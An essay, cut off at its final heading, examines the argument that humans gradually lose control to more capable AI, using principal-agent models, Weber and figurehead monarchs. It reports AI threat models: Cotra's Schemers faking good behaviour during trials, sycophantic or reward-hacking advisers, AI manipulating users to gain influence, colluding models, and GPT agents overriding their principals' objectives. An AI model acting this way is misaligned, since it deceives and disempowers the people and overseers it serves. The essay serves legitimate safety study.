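# Loss of control through inferiority: whether less capable actors gradually lose their resources to more capable AI systems

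## The argument that the less capable lose control

The argument from loss of control through inferiority holds that people who live among AI systems much better than they are at making decisions will gradually stop deciding what happens, even if nobody attacks them and they remain legally in charge. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a list taken from the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with John Opie's painting of the coronation of Henry VI of England, who inherited his throne as a baby. A child king has official power but struggles to act in his own interests because his advisers are so much more competent than he is.

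An existential risk, in the sense of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, is a risk that humankind dies out or that its influence over the long-run future shrinks drastically. Grace and Young get there in four steps:

1. AI systems will become far better than people at making decisions.
2. So most decisions will probably go to AI systems.
3. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
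4. A future that people do not control will probably be bad for them.

The argument starts from a capability gap, which is how much better one actor is than another at making decisions that achieve its goals. In AI Impacts' wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, the advantage can be in quality of thought, cost or speed. Lower cost alone could be enough. A system no wiser than a human manager would still end up making the manager's decisions if it cost a hundredth of the manager's salary.

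In this argument, people hand decisions to AI systems because those who don't will be at a disadvantage. According to AI Impacts, people may soon rarely drive cars for this reason, and the same may happen to every use of human judgement where competence matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company that keeps strict human oversight will probably lose ground to rivals that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers.

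The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "most decisions" to "lost control". A passenger in a self-driving car leaves thousands of decisions about steering and braking to the car, but she still chooses the destination and gets there. Control therefore depends less on how many decisions people delegate than on which ones they keep and whether they can take back the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction. People routinely delegate while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority, and permanent disempowerment requires that they lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how those means could disappear through a series of decisions that each save somebody time or money. AI-run operations set a pace that only more AI can match, infrastructure and markets come to depend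 on them, and switching them off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

On the full wiki page, AI Impacts adds a premise to the four-step version, that AI systems will often be able to make decisions nobody assigned to them because superior decision-making will let them manipulate situations. This makes the argument much stronger but also harder to establish. In the four-step version, people lose only what they hand over, so they could in principle lose less by handing over less. That restraint would no longer protect them if AI systems could also make decisions they weren't given.

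AI Impacts names three people who probably endorse the argument, though Young is only about 80 per cent confident that they would endorse this use of their words. The three describe rather different problems. Ajeya Cotra compares people to a young heir who must hire adults to run his company. Richard Ngo describes AI assistants that manipulate their users until the assistants effectively run large corporations, which is an example of the extra premise. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is concerned about the size of the management task.

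### Christiano in 2014

The oldest of the three passages is from *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (Christiano, 2014), published on the blog *Rational Altruist* eight years before ChatGPT. Christiano then put the chance of human-level AI in his lifetime at more than one in five. He expected much faster economic growth and a steep fall in human wages, and thought both were relatively likely and, on balance, good for people. He also predicted that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future. He considered this more speculative, probably harmful, and easier to prevent through coordination.

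In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano argued that human desire is almost the only force that pushes the future in a chosen direction. He saw companies as the weak beginnings of a rival force, but PepsiCo, his example, remains subject to human interests because it consists of people working together under a legal duty to other people. An autonomously managed firm could pursue a goal that is useful to society as a means but worthless as an end. Christiano doubted that people could keep setting all the goals, with machines as assistants, as the economy grew. He asked his readers to imagine a minority of 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, then 70 trillion. He expected AI systems left to themselves to outnumber and outperform those under close human management. He still hoped that people would remain fairly rich in absolute terms, mainly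 because they would own some of the machines.

The expectation that machines would take over was already old. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) quote Alan Turing's remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" and warn that the transition could be quite sudden. Christiano's argument does not depend on a sudden transition. Three months before the PepsiCo post, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), he had raised the possibility that influence would pass to machines with alien values without any particular catastrophe. He borrowed Nick Bostrom's terms to say that the world might end in a "whimper" rather than a "bang".

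### What control is

AI Impacts does not define control. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* reports that existing definitions of loss of control differ widely, with some including failures that current systems already produce and others applying only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to do and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without any action, and a lottery winner did not control her win, because she could not have relied on it.

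They also write the definition as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system, meaning whatever someone uses to pursue the goal, such as a thermostat, a staff or a government. Then *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. Someone is in control of *g* if at least one system with *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes is available to them. So a person can control one goal and not another, and control comes in levels. For example, a delivery company can get its parcels delivered without deciding when its drivers brake.

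According to Chin and colleagues, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change, as a traveller does by booking a later flight after finding the road closed. They need a working control loop, which repeatedly senses what is happening, decides on a response and intervenes. They also need what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough for whatever the environment produces. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose owner never lets it run at full power. Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must fit the system's overall goal well enough. If a delivery driver steals the parcels, the company loses control of its deliveries even though the driver has full control of the truck.

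A capability gap affects all of these. An owner who cannot follow what an AI system is doing has a faulty sense of the situation, and one who needs a week to respond to events that last an hour lacks variety. The gap can also reduce people's control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that lose some control because they are swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

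The child king shows why the condition about foregone conclusions matters. Suppose he has learned to order only what his ministers already intend to do. Every order succeeds, so he would count as extremely powerful if we measured power only by goals achieved. But the same things would have happened if he had given no orders. Control over resources is therefore the ability to set goals for them, change those goals, and reliably get them carried out. We can test whether an owner has this control by seeing whether her new goals are carried out when she changes her mind.

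### An heir and her fund

Losing control is easily confused with losing wealth, losing ground to others, or falling victim to a coup. An heir, for example, might take outright ownership of $10 million when a trust ends and keep the former trustee on to invest it. He is her delegate, a person or AI system that decides on an owner's behalf. She has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and may overrule or dismiss him. Real authority belongs to whoever actually determines what happens. She has it too if she studies his proposals, rejects some and sees her changes carried out. If she cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one and signs them all, he has real authority, though she still owns all the money. She is then a figurehead, someone with formal authority but little or no real authority.

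An investor can lose control of her $10 million fund without becoming poorer. If the fund grows to $20 million while all wealth in the economy doubles, she has more money and the same share of the total. A relative loss is a fall in an actor's share of all resources, and it can happen without any loss of control. If she picks every investment herself and the fund grows to only $12 million while the economy's wealth doubles, her share falls by 40 per cent, even though she has more money than before. An absolute loss is a fall in the amount of resources an actor can use. If a slump halved everybody's wealth, she would suffer an absolute loss of $5 million, but her share would stay the same.

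Separately, the loss of control can be gradual or sudden. She might read every proposal in the first year, only summaries by the third, and nothing by the tenth, without anyone having taken anything from her. Or the manager might forge her signature one night and empty an account that she had directed closely for ten years. A loss can also be both gradual and sudden. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) describes an "accumulative" loss, in which vulnerabilities build up until some trigger causes control to be lost.

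A figurehead's outcomes depend on congruence, the probability that the choice her delegate prefers also serves her. If congruence is close to one, she may do very well, but she still lacks control if her delegate would quietly ignore any new goal of hers that he thought unwise.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the slow version to humankind. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence step by step as AI systems replace them in the economy, culture and the state. They argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people largely because they needed people's work and participation, so a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose relative economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic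 needs because, for instance, AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Their relative version includes both a falling share of wealth and a falling part in economic decisions. These may well occur together, but the heir's case shows that each needs its own evidence.

### Which steps need AI systems with aims of their own

A capability gap can open even if no AI system wants anything, and people can hand over decisions to AI systems that have no motives. This distinguishes the argument from another on the same list, which Grace and Young call "competent non-aligned agents" and which starts from AI systems that pursue goals incompatible with human welfare.

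*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss, AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. The four-step argument relies on passive loss. The premise about unassigned decisions adds active loss, because a system that uses manipulation to gain influence over a decision must be pursuing a goal.

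An AI system's aim of taking control may come from a person rather than from the system itself. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of both its developers and its users. An aligned system pursues what the people it acts for want. The same report notes that a single motivated person could instruct a capable system to resist interference and ignore later requests. Surveys do not always distinguish between these routes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses one category for both people delegating key decisions and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control, so a rating of that category cannot show which of the two worried the experts.

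Human weakness alone is not enough to show that losing control would lead to a bad future. AI systems could have aims that conflict with human ones. The competitive drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also lead there, as firms and states follow incentives away from what people want, even if no machine seeks power. But Chin and colleagues point out that losing control does not automatically cause harm. Christiano likewise allowed that machines might make decisions that serve human interests, or hold worthwhile values of their own.

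AI Impacts lists two counterarguments. First, people already have software that is far superior to them and makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will, yet it generally does not seem to disempower them. Second, people avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than any individual, and they could protect themselves from AI systems in the same way, by tracking which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for users.

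## How an owner's authority becomes nominal

An owner who can't judge her delegate's proposals often does best to approve them anyway. The sociologist Max Weber described rulers in this position a century ago in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*. He wrote that, next to a trained official, the political master is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert".

Weber did not think stronger legal powers would change this. He applied the remark to hereditary monarchs, elected presidents, parliaments that can bring down a government, and peoples with the right to hold referendums and remove officials. A parliament can dismiss a minister without understanding the ministry's files, but it will depend just as much on the officials who brief the next minister.

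Weber thought that officials also widen the gap on purpose by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. He accepted that diplomats and generals have good reasons for some of this secrecy. But he thought officials defend the "official secret" far beyond those cases and instinctively resist a parliament's attempts to inform itself.

He pointed out that experts do not rule merely because they are indispensable. If being indispensable were enough, slaves would have held power wherever free people avoided work. A bureaucracy will also work for almost anyone who takes charge of it. An occupying army need only replace the most senior officials, and the rest carry on. When Bismarck resigned after years of making his ministers dependent on him, he was surprised to see them continue their work undismayed. So a ruler who knows what to order may well get it done, but he depends on the officials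 for most of what he needs to know to give a good order.

### A model of approval

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) bases a mathematical model on Weber's point that unequal information separates formal from real authority. An owner (the "principal" in economics) and a delegate (the "agent") can carry out at most one of three or more projects, which all look alike at first. Some are harmful enough that neither party would choose a project at random.

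The owner and the delegate both study the projects. The owner learns exactly what each project would yield with probability *E*, and the delegate does with probability *e*. Otherwise they learn nothing. Studying takes effort, and the effort required rises steeply as the probability approaches one.

The outcome depends on who has learned the projects' payoffs. If the owner knows them, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the delegate knows them, he proposes his own favourite. This is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is congruence, and she approves it because doing nothing would be worth zero. If neither knows the payoffs, they do nothing.

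Congruence, α, is strictly a probability only in a special case of the model, where two projects are worth considering and one yields *B* to the owner while the other yields her nothing. In that case, α is the chance that she and the delegate prefer the same project. In the general case, α is the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the project the delegate prefers.

The owner in this model approves the delegate's project because she doesn't know which project is best, not because she is lazy or deceived. She would approve it even if he proved to her that it would earn half as much as the best one.

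The delegate has real authority whenever he knows the payoffs and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Before the cost of her effort, the owner's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose the heir with the $10 million fund can identify the best investment 60 per cent of the time, and her manager can 50 per cent of the time. She then replaces him with an AI system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, AI trading makes the markets so complicated that her own success rate falls to 5 per cent.

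| Situation | *E* | *e* | Delegate's real authority | Her payoff if α = 0.9 | Her payoff if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78*B* | 0.66*B* |
| AI system, and she understands as much as before | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.94*B* | 0.71*B* |
| AI system, and she understands much less | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86*B* | 0.32*B* |

The delegate's real authority rises from 0.20 in the first row to 0.90 in the last, although the heir's legal rights do not change. The effect on her payoff depends on congruence (α). She ends up better off than she was with the human manager when α = 0.9, loses about half of her payoff when α = 0.3, and breaks even when α is about 0.78.

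Her loss in the last row comes from the fall in her own understanding, not from the more capable delegate. In the middle row, where only the delegate improves, she gains at either level of congruence. This holds generally in the model if α is positive and she knows its value. She could keep checking as much as before and collect the extra value of better proposals, so if she chooses to check more or less, she must do at least as well.

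### Why an owner stops checking

Checking is worth less than it seems, because some of the time the delegate would have found her something good anyway. If the owner raises *E* slightly, she gets *B* in the extra cases where she now knows the answer, but gives up the *e*α*B* she could have expected from the delegate in those same cases. The return to checking is therefore

*B*(1 − *e*α),

and she should check until a little more effort would cost more than that.

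As *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the return falls from 0.55*B* to 0.145*B* for a delegate with α = 0.9, so it is sensible for an owner to stop reading this delegate's proposals. For a delegate with α = 0.3, the return falls only from 0.85*B* to about 0.72*B*, so she should keep reading nearly as carefully as before.

If *e* is 0.95, an owner who believes that α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will think that checking returns 0.145*B*, when it returns almost five times as much. Suppose that a level of checking *E* costs her *BE*²/2. She would choose *E* = 0.145 instead of about 0.72, which would be best for her, and her payoff after costs would be 0.38*B* instead of 0.54*B*. She is also unlikely to notice her mistake. She finds out that her delegate prefers a different option by working out the right answer herself, and she now does this in about 14 decisions out of 100 rather than 71.

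An uninformed owner can sometimes protect herself. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the serious candidates would lose her money, and the delegate can prove which projects are safe, she can refuse to approve a project until he proves it safe. This rules out the worst project, though she still can't pick the best one. If his proposals were harmful on average, she would do better to reject them all, so such a delegate gets approval only from an owner who misjudges him. The damage can then be large. With α = −1 and the figures in the last row of the table, she would expect to lose 0.85*B*.

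The effort that checking takes matters as much as the benefit. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner who supervises many subordinates has less attention for each and ends up endorsing projects she would otherwise have rejected. Their example is the large American conglomerates of the 1960s, whose headquarters oversaw too many units to understand their strategies. Yet the model implies that a company should always take on slightly more subordinates than its owner can comfortably supervise. People put more effort into proposals when they don't expect to be overruled, and an overloaded owner can credibly promise not to interfere. She would be better off promising to spend the time on leisure, but nobody would believe her. This reason for accepting overload would not apply to an AI system that works equally hard whether or not it expects to be overruled.

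Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, a product becomes obsolete after *T* days, and the owner can launch the delegate's version now or delay while she looks for a better one. Ignoring interest, she should launch without checking if α/(1 − α) is at least *hT*, where *h* is her daily chance of finding the best version when she starts looking. If *h* is 10 per cent and α is 0.9, she should launch any product that will be obsolete within 90 days without checking it. If α is 0.3, the limit is about four days. An economy in which AI systems make products and plans obsolete faster would therefore push even fairly suspicious owners towards approving them without checking.

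Paying a delegate for results also gives him more real authority. A bonus encourages him to look for projects and may lead him to recommend the one the owner prefers, so she has less reason to check. General Electric ran its mature businesses this way in the 1980s, with budget-based bonuses and little attention from head office. Head office was much more involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Co-ownership can also weaken supervision, because each owner does all the work of her own checking but receives only part of the benefit.

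Finally, the delegate may be able to make checking harder. Suppose he knows which projects aren't worth studying and can tell the owner or keep it to himself. Let β be the fraction of his maximum private benefit that he can expect if she picks her favourite project. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains from helping her only if β is greater than *e*. So a delegate with β = 0.7 will share what he knows when *e* is 0.5 and keep quiet when *e* is 0.95. This gives Weber's secretive officials a motive that gets stronger as they become more competent. But an AI system that gains nothing from getting its way has no reason in this model to hide anything.

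All this makes real authority hard to measure from outside. Counting how often an owner overrules her delegate is unreliable because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, a delegate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. An owner who never says no might be a figurehead, or she might have so much control that nobody proposes anything she would reject. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people in the organisation try to win over.

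### Choosing a delegate one cannot judge

Aghion and Tirole assume the owner knows the degree of congruence, but the young heir in a thought experiment by Ajeya Cotra has to guess it. In a guest post for Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company from his parents and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run the company, invest his money and look after him, including choosing his school and deciding when he sees the dentist. He can hold interviews and work trials but can't see CVs or check references.

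With so much money at stake, all sorts of people apply. Cotra's Saints want to look after the boy's long-term interests. Her Sycophants will do whatever makes him happy now or satisfies the letter of his instructions, and her Schemers want the company for their own purposes.

The boy could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but he doesn't know enough to recognise a good plan, and a Schemer will describe whichever one gets him hired. He could choose the adult whose decisions are most like his own, but a company run as an eight-year-old would run it will probably fail, and a Schemer can imitate a child until he gets the job. He could also let several adults take turns in charge and keep the one who produces the best results, but Sycophants and Schemers both have an incentive to make their results look good during a trial.

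A test helps the boy only if Saints pass it more often than the others do. Suppose the applicants are equally divided among Saints, Sycophants and Schemers. If everybody passes, his chance of hiring a Saint is still one in three. Now suppose he tests for agreement with his own choices. If half of the Saints fail because they tell him he is wrong, and everyone else passes, his chance drops to one in five, even though the test has made him more confident.

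Cotra uses the hiring process as an analogy for training. Developers reward an AI model for behaviour that looks good to them but can see little of what goes on inside it. Her example is a financial adviser model that earns approval by making its customers money and learns to invest their money in Ponzi schemes because the returns look superb. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, customers estimate α from results they can see and then rely on that estimate for results they can't.

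Cotra calls the analogy imperfect and describes two views of it. Optimists think it treats models too much like people, since advanced models may have no long-term goals and may behave more like tools. They also expect that a model which gives honest answers where people can check them will probably do so where people can't. Pessimists think training will tend to produce long-term goals, because having such goals is a simple and natural way to do well at complicated tasks. They also think Saints will be hard to find. How much the heir's story should worry us depends on which side is right. If good behaviour carries over from the decisions an owner can judge to those she can't, her ignorance does her little harm, and she can learn most of what she needs to know from a short trial.

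### Do smarter agents cost more?

Economists have long studied people who must rely on others who know more than they do. The economist Robin Hanson (2019) argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this work gives little support to fears about highly capable AI delegates. He was responding to a later scenario by Christiano, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, until people can no longer influence where society is going.

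Hanson's argument is about agency rents, the extra earnings an agent can extract because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson thinks these rents should grow roughly in line with the activity, so if we do twice as much through agents, we lose about twice as much to them and still come out ahead. For Christiano to be right, as Hanson reads him, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the gains that people ended up worse off.

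Hanson also points out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, and that these models typically produce modest rents. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that smarter agents would leave the child worse off on average, and suspects the child would be better off. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different needs to argue for it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is also confident that the older work applies, and calls principal-agent theory and the common law of agency robust frameworks for many of the problems posed by AI agents that already browse the web and work as personal assistants.

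Aghion and Tirole's model supports Hanson up to a point, since an owner who knows α never loses from a more capable delegate. But small rents don't show that the owner is in control. In that model, many potential delegates compete for the job and the winner earns a wage of zero, yet he can still have real authority over the owner's decisions 90 per cent of the time.

Alexis Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents, and he said it didn't. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and gather influence, then later use that influence outside any task people had given them. Carlier and Davidson illustrate the difference with an agent who spends his earnings on a gun and shoots his principal, which harms the principal greatly but isn't an agency rent.

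They also question how much economists have learned about owners who are less capable than their delegates. After an extensive search, which included asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. Economists more often study the opposite case, such as a sophisticated company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson is right that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, but this is weak evidence that they wouldn't be, because hardly anyone seems to have modelled agents who are smarter than their principals.

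Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson take a counterexample from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which somebody asks an AI system to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it invents a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model that begins with a complete list of the agent's options excludes this sort of accident. They think adding surprises to the model would not help much, because the result would follow almost directly from whichever surprise the modeller chose.

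Hanson replied in the comments that real employers are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to add unawareness to their models if the models explained real agency problems badly without it. He also complained that critics can accuse any theory of resting on doubtful assumptions. Carlier and Davidson answered that a sudden and very large gap in intelligence would produce unawareness on a different scale from anything in ordinary work. They conceded that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario.

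Hanson lists several things that make agency problems worse, including hidden information and actions, noisy evidence about results, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. He claims that smarter agents cause no more trouble if everything else stays equal. But everything else probably wouldn't stay equal, because a widening capability gap would hide more of the agent's reasoning from the owner. Other changes could help the owner. Carlier and Davidson note that copying an AI system is much easier than training another human expert, so competition among AI agents could be fierce and their rents low. But copies might also find it easier to coordinate.

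Experiments could settle some of this. In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. So conflicts of interest occur between people and AI agents, but two models and one task can't show whether these conflicts grow with capability.

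The two sides also disagree about economists' usual assumption that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too if* cites child rulers deposed by their advisers as an agency failure that economists seldom list. A commenter objected that such cases are informative only if advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. Carlier and Davidson expect that people would stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement. Another reader doubted that people would notice the problem in time.

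Another commenter thought enforcement was irrelevant, because developers give an AI system its motives directly, and a system with the right motives needs no court. But economists have long known that no contract covers every situation, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that the rewards developers use in training are unavoidably incomplete in the same way. Cotra's Sycophant keeps to the letter of his contract, so better enforcement would not stop him.

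### Reputation and competition

Shoppers couldn't run a supermarket's supply chain or audit its accounts, yet supermarkets don't seem to have taken over their lives. Grace and Young draw on cases like this to suggest that reputation and competition could also protect users of AI systems.

This would fix much of what is wrong with the heir's position. The boy makes one enormous hire on his own, whereas customers make many small ones and can learn from each other's experience. Weber's rulers could not switch providers either, since a state normally has a single civil service and falls into chaos if it stops working. If a company cheats its customers, its rivals can advertise the fact. Cotra's optimists hope for a similar check among AI systems, where developers would reward one model for reporting another's misbehaviour.

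In the 2023 version of the heir's story that AI Impacts quotes, the boy can consult referees, but Cotra doubts that he could tell who has his interests at heart, because he has no adult ally to help him. Reputation doesn't remove the need for somebody who can judge. Customers can usually rely on journalists, regulators and other experts who understand a company's business about as well as its managers do. If AI systems far outperformed every human expert, the people checking them would have to depend on other AI systems for much of their evidence.

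The remedy would then depend on how independent those systems are of one another. Suppose three AI advisers each approve a disastrous plan 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it once in a thousand cases. If they share a flaw because their makers trained them in the same way, all three could approve it once in ten. Cotra's pessimists have a worse case in mind, in which most of the models are Schemers and gain more by cooperating with one another than by helping people catch other Schemers.

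Competition for users also improves only what users notice. It should raise congruence where customers can see results, as when an airline passenger knows whether her suitcase arrived. But a saver may never learn whether a different adviser would have left her with a larger pension. When customers can't see results, competition may reward the adviser who is best at seeming trustworthy, and the boy can end up with a Sycophant for the same reason.

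Even when reputation works well, it won't make owners check more. When a reliable rating shows the heir that her adviser's α is high, she has less to gain from checking, so she sensibly reads less. She may do very well out of this. But her control is then largely her ability to replace the adviser, and it lasts only as long as she can do so without losing too much.

Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which the delegate acts without asking and the owner can reverse his decision afterwards at a cost. She does so only when the mistake would cost her more than reversing it. If leaving an AI provider costs the heir $3 million, she will put up with a $1 million mistake but leave over a $10 million one. If her staff, records and customers come to depend on the provider so much that leaving would cost $12 million, she will stay even after discovering the $10 million mistake.

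## What happened to figurehead rulers

Grace and Young compare humankind to Henry VI of England, who became king in 1422 at nine months old. A council of nobles and bishops governed for him for fifteen years and then handed power back. His rule collapsed when he was an adult, but he did not lose his kingdom to his advisers. In other cases, ministers kept the power they held for a weak ruler, and some also took the throne.

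A ruler's control rested on reliable information, the power to appoint officials, revenue, armed force and the title itself. The order in which a ruler lost these can suggest why. If incompetence was to blame, the ruler should lose information and appointments first, because they depend most on judgement, whereas a ruler should lose soldiers and money first if somebody else had simply become stronger.

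### The last Merovingian kings

The Merovingians ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the fifth century until 751. Their last kings are known as figureheads mostly because of *The Life of Charlemagne* by Einhard, a courtier of the early ninth century. Einhard describes a king who sits on the throne with long hair and a long beard and gives ambassadors answers that others have suggested to him or even imposed on him. The king travels to the yearly assembly in an ox-cart. He owns one country estate with a small income and otherwise depends on an allowance from the mayor of the palace, the chief officer of the court, who runs the government at home and abroad.

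The kings lost their outlying provinces first. According to *Airs of empire*, a review in La Vie des idées of a history by Dumézil, they had lost control of Germany and Burgundy by the 640s. By the end of the 670s, civil wars had permanently shifted power from the kings to the nobles. From 687 one noble family, the Pippinids, governed the palace, so they could decide who held office and what the king heard. The kings had therefore begun to lose land and soldiers well before they were giving scripted answers to ambassadors.

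The Merovingian kings lost their title last. In the middle of the seventh century a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on one of the Frankish thrones, and rival Franks killed Grimoald for it. His relatives were more careful. Charles Martel, the mayor who led the Frankish armies, left the throne empty when a king died in 737, but in 743 his sons installed another Merovingian, Childeric III. The historian Ian Wood considers the kings' authority insignificant from 719, but adds that the mayors' family still seems to have thought it needed a Merovingian to legitimize its power and limit opposition from other aristocrats. So the almost empty title delayed the family's takeover of the throne for about 32 years. In 751 Martel's son Pepin took the crown and sent Childeric to a monastery. Einhard attributes the deposition to an order from the pope. Commentators have disagreed about the pope's role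 ever since, and McKitterick (2000) observes in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals* that they have tended to read their own constitutional concerns into it.

Einhard is a poor witness to whether the kings were incompetent. In his preface he calls Charlemagne, Pepin's son, his foster-father and says he is greatly indebted to him. Brittain (2025), in a blog post on the dynasty, points out that accounts from the sixth and seventh centuries are full of murders, plots and energetic kings, and that the weak kings appear suddenly in Einhard, two generations after the dynasty fell. Einhard's chapter on the family describes men without money, staff or anything to decide. It doesn't mention their intelligence, though Brittain takes him to mean that they were mentally impaired.

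Modern historians have tried to rehabilitate some of the later Merovingian kings. Wood counts several strong ones after 639, the traditional start of the decline. A Chinese journal article, *An Analysis of Nothingness of Royal Power*, criticizes both the traditional view and the rehabilitation, arguing that the kings kept some visible power after the middle of the seventh century while defects in the system of succession weakened its basis. Several kings came to the throne as small children, so incapacity probably did contribute to the decline, by giving repeated openings to families that already had estates and armed followers. Einhard himself notes that the office of mayor of the palace usually went to men of high birth and ample wealth.

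### Emperors who kept the title

Japan's emperors come closer to what the argument from inferiority predicts. In 858 the nobleman Fujiwara no Yoshifusa began an ordinary regency for his eight-year-old grandson, Emperor Seiwa. But in the 880s Yoshifusa's heir Mototsune went on governing for adult emperors. The Fujiwara did this without an army of their own and without having to fight a battle. They married their daughters to emperors, brought up the resulting princes in their own households and encouraged emperors to abdicate young. The emperors lost control of information and appointments first.

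This loss was reversible. Emperor Go-Sanjō, whose mother was not a Fujiwara, came to the throne in 1068 and began to govern for himself. His son Shirakawa later abdicated but ran the court for decades as a retired emperor.

The emperors' later loss of power to warriors was much harder to undo. From 1185 Minamoto no Yoritomo, who became shogun (the country's chief military commander), placed his own men as governors in the provinces and as stewards on the estates that provided the court's income. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba tried to overthrow the shogunate. Its army took Kyoto within weeks, and the victors exiled him and confiscated his supporters' land. Emperor Go-Daigo regained power in 1333 with the help of warriors, but one of them drove him out three years later.

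The emperors kept their title, and opponents of the last shogun rallied around it in 1868. The shoguns sometimes lost their power too. After Yoritomo's death, his widow's family, the Hōjō, governed on behalf of a series of shoguns, some of them small boys brought from Kyoto. During that period, neither the emperor nor the shogun, who was formally his delegate, actually ruled.

In India, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II lost his soldiers and his money first. He was an adult who had led armies. When he claimed the throne in 1759, most provincial governors had long since stopped sending their taxes to Delhi, and the minister who had arranged his father's murder held the city. In 1764 the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, defeated an alliance that included him. In August 1765 he granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in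 exchange for 2.6 million rupees a year, which the Company stopped paying within a decade.

The East India Company took over the government of Bengal from the Mughal emperor's officials, although it was, if anything, worse at the work than they were. It knew so little about taxing Bengal that it left the collection to Indian deputies until 1772. Shah Alam remained emperor until he died in 1806, and the Company went on minting coins in his name.

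### Two rulers who took power back

Edward III of England was fourteen when his mother, Isabella, and her ally Roger Mortimer forced his father off the throne in 1327 and began to govern in the boy's name. Mortimer kept informers around Edward. Edward first arranged with the pope that letters expressing his real wishes would contain the words *Pater Sancte* ("Holy Father") in his own handwriting, so that the pope could tell them from letters Mortimer had dictated. One night in October 1330, Edward and about two dozen companions entered Nottingham Castle through an underground passage and seized Mortimer, who was hanged the following month.

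The Kangxi emperor of China came to the throne in 1661, aged six, with four regents. One of them, Oboi, came to dominate the others and in 1667 forced through the execution of a fellow regent against the emperor's wishes. Kangxi formally began to rule for himself that year, but Oboi continued to act much as he had before. In 1669 the emperor, now fifteen, had Oboi arrested. In the popular version, Oboi was overpowered by a group of boys whom Kangxi had kept at court to practise wrestling. Kangxi then ruled until 1722.

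Both rulers got everything back by removing one man. Mortimer and Oboi had given orders in the ruler's name to officials and soldiers who owed the ruler obedience, so few people had a reason to keep obeying them once they were gone. Both had also frightened other powerful men, Mortimer by having the king's uncle executed earlier in 1330. Childeric III could not have regained power by removing Pepin, because Pepin's family had spent generations building up its own land and followers, and a brother or son would have been ready to take his place.

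### Henry VI and his council

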